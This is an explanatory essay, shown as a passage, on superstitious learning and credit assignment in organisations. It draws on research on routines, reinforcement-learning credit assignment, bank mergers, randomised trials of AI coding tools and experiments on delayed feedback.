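# Superstitious Learning and Credit Assignment When AI Shapes Many Decisions

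## What superstitious learning and credit assignment are

Superstitious learning feels convincing but gets the link between action and outcome wrong. For example, a sales team changes its pitch in the month a rival goes bankrupt, sees orders rise, and teaches the new pitch to every recruit from then on. The standard definition comes from *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organisations learn from their past.

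Credit assignment is the problem, first studied in computer science, of working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a good or bad outcome. Anyone who learns from results has to solve it somehow, and an organisation that solves it wrongly and trusts the answer has learned a superstition. Organisation scholars later took up the problem. For instance, *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) models organisations that must learn over long chains of actions.

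### Routines, targets and repetition

Levitt and March start by observing that organisations act mostly by routine. A routine is any rule, procedure or habit that an organisation uses to act and to store its lessons, including a warehouse's reorder rule and unwritten beliefs about which customers pay late. Routines outlast the people who follow them, and they preserve lessons without the history behind them. A new stock clerk is told to hold two weeks' supply of an item, but not about the bad winter that prompted the instruction.

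Organisations judge routines against a target, the level of performance above which they count an outcome as a success. They distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either, so a firm that beats its target narrowly may learn much the same lesson as one that beats it by a wide margin. Targets also change over time, and researchers most often assume that a target follows some moving average of past results.

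Organisations then learn by trial and error. They become more likely to use a routine after it has accompanied success, and less likely after it has accompanied failure. They may also search a pool of alternative routines and adopt better ones as they find them. Levitt and March concede that theorists leave the process behind trial and error largely unspecified. Nothing in it requires anyone to check whether a routine caused the success, so an organisation can come to favour a routine simply because success followed it.

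Often that is enough. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell steadily as a factory built more of them, roughly as Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe, Cₙ the cost of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the labour cost by about a fifth. But airframe building is easy to learn from, because the factory repeats nearly the same job many times and can count the hours each one took.

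### When results say nothing about the routine

Levitt and March say superstitious learning occurs when the experience of learning is compelling but "the connections between actions and outcomes are misspecified". Both conditions matter, because a manager who holds a mistaken theory loosely will probably drop it when the next result contradicts it, whereas a firm that has written the theory into its procedures and trained people in it has much more to undo.

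The definition is easiest to grasp in two limiting cases. In the first, an organisation succeeds whatever it does, because times are good or its target is low. Whichever routine it tries first meets the target, gets the credit and displaces the others. The organisation grows committed to a way of working that it chose early and fairly arbitrarily, and it takes each year's success as further confirmation.

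An organisation that fails whatever it does, because times are bad or its target is out of reach, blames each routine in turn. It keeps changing routines without finding one that works, and may throw out a sound routine along with the poor ones. People in both organisations feel strongly that they are learning, but neither set of results contains any information about which routine is better.

Real organisations fall between these extremes, but the way they set targets can push them towards one or the other. If a target adjusts very quickly, it stays so close to current performance that whether the organisation meets it is almost a matter of chance. If it adjusts very slowly, the organisation succeeds or fails for long stretches. When firms set their targets at the industry average, some stay persistently above target and others persistently below. Careers can have the same effect, because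 firms promote managers who have had good results. Levitt and March describe the resulting self-confidence of top executives as partly superstitious, since it leads them to overrate their control over the risks their organisations face.

Levitt and March still regard the lessons of experience stored in routines as an important part of what makes organisations intelligent. They hold that learning should be judged against bargaining, deliberate choice and selection, which also lead to mistakes.

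### Three obstacles in experience itself

Some of the errors occur because people neglect sample size and look for causes close to the effect in time and place. Better statisticians would still make some errors, because three further obstacles lie in the structure of experience.

History supplies few cases to learn from relative to how complicated and changeable the world is. The shortage is worst for rare, damaging events, where disputes over liability also make the evidence less clear. An organisation can borrow the experience of others or construct histories of accidents that nearly happened. But if the pooled experiences are not independent, organisations overestimate how much evidence they have, and part of what each one learns from the others repeats what it already believed. This problem matters a good deal once many firms rely on one adviser.

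Experience also has too little variety. An organisation that learns successfully settles into stable routines and stops running the experiments that would show whether something else works better. A firm can practise an inferior procedure until it outperforms a superior one that the staff have barely tried, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. Some imprecision helps. Recruits who have not fully absorbed the organisation's rules try other things, and random errors in measuring performance make some successes look like failures, which prompts a search for alternatives.

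The remaining obstacle is that the causal system behind experience is too complex. Organisations learn while others around them are also learning, so the same routine can produce different results in different years. Levitt and March write that "one organization's action is another organization's outcome." They recommend making large changes one at a time, because many small simultaneous adjustments tend to produce random drift. The advice is sound, but a firm can keep only its own procedures fixed, not those of its suppliers.

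### Where credit assignment comes from

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in board games. A game of checkers ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a player has to use that single result to judge dozens of moves. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the classic statement of the credit assignment problem in 1961. He asked whether, if a million decisions go into winning a game of chess, each could receive a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only in special cases where the decisions are largely independent, and that systems built this way solve only easy problems.

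*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) had already given a workable answer for checkers. Its program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found with a weighted sum of features, above all the balance of pieces. To learn, the program compared the score its formula gave a position directly with the score it got for the same position by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta was a sign that the formula had undervalued the position, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. A negative delta had the reverse effect. The program could therefore learn at each move without waiting for the game to end.

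Samuel's program learned quickly but erratically. He attributed part of the problem to bad opponents, whose blunders made the program's positions look better than they were, so he made smaller corrections after good surprises than after bad ones. The program also gave positions that allowed a spectacular move credit that belonged to the earlier positions that led to it. To fix this, he measured delta over more moves, until it passed a minimum size. He admitted that this could assign credit too far back, and that nobody had yet found a precise way to ensure correct assignment.

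Samuel's misplaced credit is an example of temporal credit assignment, which means dividing credit among decisions made one after another. Structural credit assignment means dividing it among decisions or decision-makers that act together. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer illustrate the structural kind with robot soccer, where a learning algorithm has to judge how much one player contributed to the team's win. They also show that the two forms are mathematically interchangeable in a standard class of problems, because a single agent moving through a series of states can be rewritten as a team with one member for each state, all choosing at once. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an investigator needs dated records to trace a sequence of decisions and information from several organisations to compare the contributions of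 a team.

Researchers also use the term "structural credit assignment" within a single decision. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, uses it for sharing credit among the component structures or internal decisions that could have led to one action. For a stock order, these components include a forecast, a formula that turns the forecast into a quantity, and a planner who may adjust the result.

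Credit assignment is still an open problem after sixty years of work. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, still has to work with noisy, delayed feedback that carries little information about causes. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this makes it hard to tell whether an outcome came from luck or informed decisions, and the mathematical nature of credit remains poorly understood.

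### AI-influenced decisions and shared model bias

An AI-influenced decision is one that an AI system made, recommended or supplied the information for. This deliberately wide definition covers software that places an order by itself, a planner who approves a suggested quantity, and a planner who works out the quantity by hand after reading a model's delivery forecast, even though she may well regard the decision as entirely her own.

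A shared model bias is a systematic error that recurs wherever organisations use the same model, or models that make similar errors. Even a small bias accumulates over many decisions because it goes in the same direction each time, whereas random errors vary from case to case and tend to cancel out.

Levitt and March briefly discussed automated advice in 1988, when it came from expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. They warned that such systems probably make learning harder, because they retrieve an organisation's lessons so reliably that they remove the accidental experiments and casual checks that come with human forgetfulness. Today's models work differently, and some give varying answers to the same question, but the warning still applies to a forecasting model that gives every planner in a firm the same figure.

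### Four firms and one forecast

This example and its figures are invented. A manufacturer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a retailer in the same supply chain all order stock on the advice of one AI model. The model understates delivery times by 10%.

Suppose each firm sells about 100 units a day and deliveries take ten days. A firm that knew this would reorder when its stock fell to 1,200 units, enough to cover the expected demand of 1,000 during the wait and leave a buffer of 200. The model forecasts nine days, so the firm reorders at 1,100. That is only about 8% too low, but it leaves a buffer of 100 units, half of what the planners think they have.

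What the error does depends on how much customers buy during the ten days.

| Demand during the wait | Units short with a correct forecast | Units short on the model's advice | Shortage due to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,150 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

With demand at 1,050, the biased advice looks excellent because the firm carried less stock and lost nothing, so trial and error will strengthen the habit of following the model. With demand at 1,300, the firm would have run short even without the bias, and anyone looking for the cause will find the surge in demand, which was real. The bias turns a good result into a bad one only in the middle row.

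The losses also come late. Goods go through three deliveries between the manufacturer and the retailer, so a shortage that begins at the factory may take about a month to reach the shop. By then a storm may have closed a road, a strike may have slowed a port and demand may have jumped, and the retailer's accounts combine the lost sales from all these causes in one column. People who expect causes to be close to their effects, and big effects to have big causes, are unlikely to suspect a forecast that was off by one day several weeks earlier.

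Supply chains can mislead people even without AI. In the beer game, participants try to maximise profits in a multistage supply chain. They receive feedback, but Denrell and colleagues note that shifts in demand mix with delays from stock building up and running down. Confusion in the four firms is therefore not evidence of a faulty model.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether there is a bad outcome, whether AI contributed to it, and whether that contribution was one error repeated in many places. Answering one does not answer the next.

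The retailer may even stop noticing the bad outcome. If it bases its sales target on its own past results, a small steady loss will lower the target within a few quarters, and the retailer will go back to recording successes.

To show that AI contributed to an outcome, we have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if a given decision, or the model behind it, had been different. The last column of the table gives this comparison. It is easy to fill in because the example stipulates the true delivery time, which a real firm would have to estimate. If a planner followed the model's advice, that shows only that the advice could have contributed to harm.

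Suppose, finally, that the model's advice did cause all four firms to lose sales. The wholesaler's loss might have come from a mistyped product code, the retailer's from an out-of-date holiday calendar, and the other two from separate faults. AI would then have contributed to all four losses without any shared bias. A shared bias could also exist without causing losses. In a year of weak demand, the 10% error could be in every order the four firms place without losing any of them a sale. Unrelated faults need a separate repair at each firm, while a shared bias needs one repair by the model's supplier and a warning to every other customer, including those that have not noticed a loss.

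## How noise and small numbers teach false lessons

The four firms will struggle to notice a 10% error in delivery times because their sales vary for so many other reasons. Such chance variation hides small but real errors. It also makes worthless changes look proven, so an organisation can become sure of a false lesson even when everyone in it reports results honestly.

### Five successes in a row

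Suppose a regional office changes its routine, but the success rate is 70% both before and after the change. The probability that the next five attempts all succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If twenty offices each try a different change that also has no effect, on average about three will see five straight successes, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will.

People in those three offices will think their one change worked, because they have not failed since. Staff in the other seventeen will seldom write up a change that did nothing. Head office may therefore hear of three apparent successes and no failures, and put all three changes in the manual.

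Five successes in a row are weak evidence that a change helped. Suppose that one change in ten is a real improvement, which raises the success rate from 70% to 80%, and that the rest have no effect. Out of 1,000 changes, about 33 of the 100 improvements will start with five straight successes, but so will about 151 of the 900 changes that have no effect. An office that sees such a run therefore has only an 18% chance of having found an improvement, and it would need 17 straight successes to raise that chance above 50%. Even a change that lowers the success rate to 65% has a 12% chance of starting with five successes.

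Chance also leads offices to discard good changes. If they drop any change that fails twice in its first five attempts, they will drop about a quarter of the real improvements. This mistake is the harder one to undo, because once an office drops a change, it stops collecting the results that would show that it works.

### How much evidence a small bias needs

The obvious protection is to collect more results before drawing a conclusion. A firm that suspects a model's advice of doing harm could compare the sites that follow the advice with sites that do not. The number of observations it needs in each group is roughly

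n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²/d²

Here d is the shift in the average outcome, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a single result from the average). The two z values depend on how much risk of error the firm accepts. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the usual significance level. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the firm an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, known as 80% power.

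With n observations in each group, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n). To keep false alarms at 5%, the firm has to ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 times that standard deviation. To exceed this threshold four times out of five, a real shift must be larger than the threshold by 0.84 times the same standard deviation. So d = (1.96 + 0.84)√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula. Because d is squared, a bias one fifth the size takes 25 times as many observations to detect.

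If a company has 40 sites that report once a month and 20 of them follow the model's advice, each group supplies 20 observations a month.

| Shift in the outcome (d) | Observations needed per group | Time needed with 20 sites per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | about 3 months |
| 0.25 | 251 | about 13 months |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | about 6½ years |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | about 163 years |

If anything, these times are underestimates. The formula assumes every report is independent evidence, but a badly run site stays badly run from month to month, and errors that sites share through a common model reduce the evidence further. The supplier would also probably replace the model several times in six years.

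Few companies would wait that long. Suppose this one tests after a year, with 240 observations in each group, and the true shift is 0.02 standard deviations. Its chance of a significant result is less than 6%, barely above the 5% it would have if there were no bias. Even if the company does its statistics correctly, any significant difference would have to be at least 0.18 standard deviations, nine times the true size. About one in four of these significant results would also point the wrong way, making the biased advice seem to help.

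A firm can improve its chances of detecting a difference by choosing a better outcome to measure. In the invented supply chain, if demand during each ten-day wait varies around 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 100, a firm with a correct forecast runs short by about 1 unit per delivery on average, and a firm that follows the model runs short by about 8. If the firm compares total sales, the difference of about 7 units is tiny beside the ordinary variation of 100, and detecting it takes roughly 2,800 deliveries in each group. If it counts the units it was short, which is zero for most deliveries, the effect size d rises to about 0.4, and around 100 deliveries in each group are enough. The formula is only approximate for a figure that is usually zero, but the gap between 100 and 2,800 is too wide for that to matter.

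### What bank mergers taught the banks

Some decisions are too rare for this arithmetic to help. Even a bank that often buys other banks may complete only one or two purchases a year, each different and with results that take years to appear.

Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, looked for superstitious learning in real mergers of this kind. Levitt and March had placed the error in the link between action and outcome. Zollo adds that managers often cannot tell whether the outcome was good, which he calls outcome ambiguity. Once a buyer has absorbed another bank, the accounts no longer show how the purchased bank is doing. Managers may then judge their skill by the number of deals they have done and fall into what Zollo calls a confidence trap, in which their confidence grows faster than their competence.

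Zollo's example is Banc One, an American bank with long experience of moving newly acquired banks onto its own computer systems. When it bought a Colorado bank that had already begun changing systems, it relied on its established routine and tried to complete that change and the move to its own systems at once. A long period of instability followed. Zollo contrasts this with the chip maker Intel, whose managers are not sure why their factories work so well and therefore copy every detail of the existing plants, down to the colour of the walls.

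To test the idea, Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States in 1996, and 51 replied. He excluded four with incomplete answers and 18 with too few acquisitions, leaving 29 banks and 167 acquisitions from 1986 to 1995. At each bank a senior manager, usually the one in charge of acquisitions or of integrating them, rated the bank's past deals on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo measured a bank's perceived past success as the share of its earlier deals rated in the top two categories.

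He then measured how the next deal turned out by comparing the buyer's share return over the following 36 months with the return on a portfolio of companies of similar size and similar market value relative to book value. The correlation between managers' ratings and this measure was 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Higher perceived past success predicted a worse result on the next deal. Zollo adjusted for the quality of the purchased bank, the size of both banks, whether they competed in the same area and how fully the buyer integrated its purchase. After these adjustments, a bank whose perceived past success was one standard deviation higher (about 38 percentage points) earned about 21 percentage points less on its next deal over the three years.

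Zollo does not rely on this link, because it could have other explanations. Unusually good records tend to be followed by more ordinary results, and managers unhappy with earlier deals may work harder on the next one. Harder work is the more serious of these explanations. Luck seems a weaker explanation than he allows, since the end of a lucky run would bring a bank's next deal back to the average, not below it.

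He therefore asked whether the link got worse with experience. If managers were learning what works, more deals should bring their judgement closer to reality, but the mismatch was larger at more experienced banks. For a bank with average experience (about 11 earlier deals), perceived success one standard deviation higher went with a return about 14 points lower. For a bank with about ten more deals, the return was about 32 points lower. The number of earlier deals had no clear benefit of its own.

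Zollo also measured two remedies, written analysis and varied experience. He measured written analysis by counting the tools a bank had developed for acquisitions, such as checklists, staffing models and manuals for converting computer systems. He reasons that managers who write a manual have to spell out their assumptions and compare what happened in different deals. He measured varied experience by how much the purchased banks had differed in profitability before the purchase. A bank with about four more tools than average, or one standard deviation, recovered about 19 points of the penalty. A bank one standard deviation above average in variety recovered about 14.

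Zollo's coefficients support the idea that many written tools eliminate the problem only for banks of average experience, although he concludes that banks with many tools escape it altogether. A bank with ten more deals and four more tools than average would still lose about 13 points, and in his data the banks with the most deals also tended to have the most tools. By the same calculation, such a bank would also need more varied experience to bring the penalty close to zero.

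The study is good evidence that confidence and results can diverge, but weaker evidence about the remedies. Banks chose whether to write manuals, and those that did may be better run in other ways. The 167 acquisitions came from only 29 banks, and the three-year periods after a bank's successive deals overlap, so the sample contains less information than 167 independent cases would. Managers also gave their ratings in 1996, when they already knew much of what had happened. Zollo did find similar results over 48 months and after allowing for differences between the most active banks. The published version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), reports the same pattern.

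### Developers who believed AI had sped them up

Zollo had to infer false confidence from a survey and share prices. An experiment that randomly assigns when people may use a tool can measure it more directly, by comparing the tool's actual effect with the effect its users believe it had. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran such an experiment with software developers in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) described the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

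The trial involved 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

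Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But a developer who has finished a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, and has to guess. After dozens of hours with the tools, the average guess was still wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

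The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for its output, reviewing that output and showing no visible activity. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for working faster. Becker and colleagues looked into whether developers were trading speed for ease and found no clear answer.

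The result applies to a narrow setting. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size. They thought AI might well help people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% longer to 39% longer, so even 246 randomised tasks were only just enough to rule out no effect. One participant later wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, about holding back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to do without AI, so the trial may have missed some of the work on which AI would have helped most.

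### What changed with newer tools

AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so people could now rely too much on the slowdown found in 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why the results were hard to use.

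| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The raw figures lean towards a speed-up, but both of the later intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their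 own) at once and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

Most of these problems lower the estimated speed-up, because the trial lost the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the raw figures, and that developers were more likely to benefit from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, is consistent with this. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across METR's whole sample and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

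Even if AI's benefit has grown, people may still misjudge it. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but typical estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. The two measures differ because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a researcher does not much need and would never have built by hand.

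METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, although they knew about the 2025 trial and may have given its result too much weight. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the survey's measures. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

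Individuals can also judge their own speed correctly but misjudge their firm's. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates and found that the tools increased coding activity without a matching increase in finished software. With AI agents, the delay arose in code review, where colleagues check changes before the firm accepts them. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A developer who submits more code sees the gain directly, but much of the added work falls on others.

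An even wider gap appeared at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks there in 2026 assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's scores on a range of AI tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These figures measure different things, and a company would not be expected to progress 12 times as fast because its staff do parts of their jobs 12 times as fast. But METR also treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).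 METR still concluded that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of that conclusion on trust.

METR has since piloted a design that does not depend on developers choosing their own tasks or agreeing to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight working hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR published this as a preliminary note with less review than its full studies receive. Because everyone in the pilot used AI,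 it measures the difference between the two models but not how much either helps compared with working without AI, and any error that both models made to the same degree would cancel out.

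## How delay sends credit to the wrong decision

A shop is running low on an item, so its planner orders more. Delivery takes ten days. On the eighth day the shelf is nearly empty, so she phones the supplier to complain, and two days later the goods arrive. The call made no difference, because the lorry was already on its way, but she will probably phone again next time because it was the last thing she did before the goods arrived.

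More results make her mistake worse, though they would help correct one caused by chance. If she phones on the eighth day of every order, the goods will arrive two days after every call, and a hundred deliveries will make her more confident in the call than one did. To find out that the call does nothing, she would have to skip it on some orders.

Delays like this are hard to avoid. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, points out that actions affect an organisation's performance through its resources and capabilities, such as trained staff or reliable machines, which take time to change. By the time a result arrives, the organisation has usually made many other decisions that might seem to have caused it.

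### Passing credit back one step at a time

Denrell and colleagues model an organisation that gets no reward until it has completed a whole sequence of actions. Most of its actions bring in nothing directly and matter only because they make a later success possible. The organisation keeps a rating of each action in each situation, and revises the rating after every move:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[R + γQ(s′,a′)]

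Here s is the organisation's current situation, or state, and a is the action it takes there. Q(s,a) is its rating of that action in that state, and the arrow means that the figure on the right replaces the old rating. R is any immediate reward. The action leads to a new state, s′, and a′ is the action the organisation rates highest there, so Q(s′,a′) is its own estimate of its prospects from s′.

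The other two symbols, γ (gamma) and α (alpha), are numbers between 0 and 1. Gamma sets how much credit an action gets for leading to a promising position. Alpha, the learning rate, sets how far each new experience moves the old rating. With α at 0.5, the new rating is the midpoint between the old rating and the latest evidence.

As in Samuel's checkers program, the organisation uses a later estimate to correct an earlier one. It relies on its beliefs about its position in place of feedback it does not yet have.

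Suppose a sales team wins contracts by visiting the customer, writing a bid and then negotiating the price. Only the signed contract brings a reward, worth 10. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every rating starts at zero.

When the team wins its first contract, the visit's rating stays at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0, because the team still rates the next step, the bid, at zero. The bid's rating stays at zero for the same reason. The negotiation brings in the contract, so its rating rises to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second contract, the bid leads to a negotiation now rated at 5, so the bid's rating rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The visit's rating stays at zero because the bid was still rated at zero when the team made the visit. The visit first gets credit on the third contract, when its rating rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.25, or about 1.01.

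| Contracts won | Rating of the visit | Rating of the bid | Rating of the negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |

If the team kept winning, the ratings would settle at 8.1 for the visit, 9 for the bid and 10 for the negotiation. The visit is therefore worth nearly as much as the negotiation, but the team takes much longer to learn this. The negotiation's rating gets halfway to its final value after one contract, the bid's after three and the visit's after five. If the team wins a contract every four months, a manager looking for savings during the first year will see a rating of zero for visits, the same as for a useless activity.

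In a chain of ten steps, the first step would get no credit until the tenth success. If γ were zero, the team would count only immediate rewards and never credit the visit or the bid.

Denrell and colleagues simulated a much harder problem to see how much this matters. An organisation has to find the right combination of ten yes-or-no choices. Only one of the 1,024 combinations gives a reward, and the organisation can change just one choice per move. It always takes the action it rates highest, choosing at random between ties. Each simulated organisation solved the problem 100 times from random starting points, keeping its ratings from one search to the next. The results are averages over 1,000 organisations.

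The first search took more than 1,000 moves on average. By the hundredth, organisations with γ at 0.9 needed about 22 moves, while those with γ at zero needed about 192. The organisations with γ at zero had learned only the final move, from combinations one choice away from the winning one. Everywhere else they still moved at random. The organisations with γ at 0.9 did not know every combination either, and often searched blindly until they reached one they recognised. After that, 92% of their moves took them closer to the goal.

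So a learner can cope with long delays if it has sensible beliefs about the positions it passes through, but its learning is only as good as those beliefs.

### Faster learning and false associations

The sales team could learn faster by passing credit further back after each win. If it revised all three ratings after the first contract, starting with the last decision, it would rate the negotiation at 5, the bid at 2.25 and the visit at 1.01. It needed three contracts to give the visit that rating when it passed credit back one step at a time.

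But the team will also credit anything else it happened to do along the way. Suppose it can either visit the customer at once or first commission a useless market report, and it happens to commission one before its first success. If it passes credit all the way back, it rates commissioning the report at about 0.46. Going straight to the customer stays at zero because the team has never tried it. A team that always takes the highest-rated action will then commission a report before every visit, and later results won't correct the mistake because the team keeps winning contracts.

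With one-step credit, the team is less likely to form this habit. After two contracts, no credit has reached either option, so the team still picks between them at random. If it goes straight to the customer on the third contract, that choice gets credit at once and becomes the routine. If it commissions a report instead, only the visit that follows gets credit, and the decision to commission a report can't get any until a fourth contract. The report becomes routine only if the team picks it on both the third and fourth contracts, a one in four chance.

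Denrell and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated organisations that passed credit back one step and others that passed it back thirty. The thirty-step organisations became much faster after a few searches but soon stopped improving. The one-step organisations took longer to improve but ended up faster. Because the first search consists of more than 1,000 mostly random moves, an organisation that credits the last thirty moves before its first success makes a routine of what the paper calls "largely a random walk".

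A partly superstitious routine can still be worth having. A firm that will run out of money within a year may be right to copy everything it did the last time it succeeded, since an inefficient routine that works is better than none. This becomes a problem if the firm survives and keeps the whole routine without a record of which parts mattered.

New people can break such a routine, but they slow the organisation down at first. In one simulation, organisations that passed credit back fifty steps replaced about a tenth of their people at once with newcomers who knew nothing. They then took roughly ten times as long to find the winning combination, more than 300 moves. In the long run they did better than organisations that had kept everyone, but only by a few moves. Organisations that passed credit back one step had fewer bad habits to lose, and turnover only made them worse. Their performance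 fell most when they lost the people responsible for the moves closest to the goal.

Denrell and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations in their model learn in a fixed world, with no rivals who are also learning. Immediate results also can't mislead these organisations, because only the last action produces a reward. Real firms often have a choice between an option that pays now and one that pays more later.

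### When the better strategy pays later

Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, studied that choice in two experiments with a simulated service firm. An early version, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, covers one experiment, in which participants decided how much to pay the firm's staff and how to organise their work. Two combinations did well. The "low road" kept labour costs down with low pay and simple, standardised jobs. The "high road" combined higher pay, training and more complex work. It was 50% more profitable, but the firm had to invest in its staff before it saw the benefit.

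A made-up example shows why delay favours the low road. Suppose the low road earns 10 a quarter from the start. The high road earns 5 a quarter for two years, while the firm trains its staff, and 15 a quarter after that. Its total profit catches up only after four years. A manager who gives up on the high road after one year has paid for the training without seeing the return. When he goes back to the low road, his profit doubles, so he seems to have been right to give up.

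The early version reports on 249 of the 859 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only a third of the recruits passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and some of those dropped out or stopped paying attention. The experiment randomly assigned participants to short or long delays, and to results with or without random noise. Participants practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters each, then named a final strategy. They earned more if that strategy performed well in the long run, so they had no financial reason to prefer quick profits.

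Participants who faced longer delays still chose strategies closer to the low road, which earned less. Longer delays reduced profit by about 3,400 of the simulation's units. Noise reduced it by about 1,600 when delays were short, but by only about a further 200 when delays were already long. Long delays seem to have already obscured which decisions worked, so noise made little further difference.

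Delay had a clear effect on average but accounted for little of the difference between participants. Together, delay, noise and personal characteristics such as age, education and experience of service work explained 7% of the variation in profit. Some participants found the high road despite long delays, and others missed it when delays were short.

The published paper also includes experienced managers. Longer delays drew both managers and general participants towards strategies with rapid returns. Rahmandad and Gary also report that delay and uncertainty can make people stick with the strategy they favoured at the start. Managers were more confident in their initial views, so they did worse than the general participants when the simulated firm did not work as they expected. Uncertainty matters more in the published paper, where it helps preserve old beliefs, than in the early version,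 where noise did harm only when delays were short.

The managers' result fits what Zollo found among experienced banks, though the cause may differ. Zollo's banks misjudged their own past deals, while these managers brought their views of how a service firm works into a simulation where those views could be wrong.

Rahmandad and Gary add that delay and uncertainty may make decision-makers more alike, especially if they start with similar beliefs. If most firms in an industry settle on the low road, a manager who wonders whether the high road works will have few examples of it to look at.

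### Why blaming the workers seems to work

The people in these experiments knew which decisions they had made, but in a company, one person often makes a decision and another deals with the result. For *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) interviewed 56 people about two improvement programmes led by the same executive in a division of an American carmaker that designed and made electronic components.

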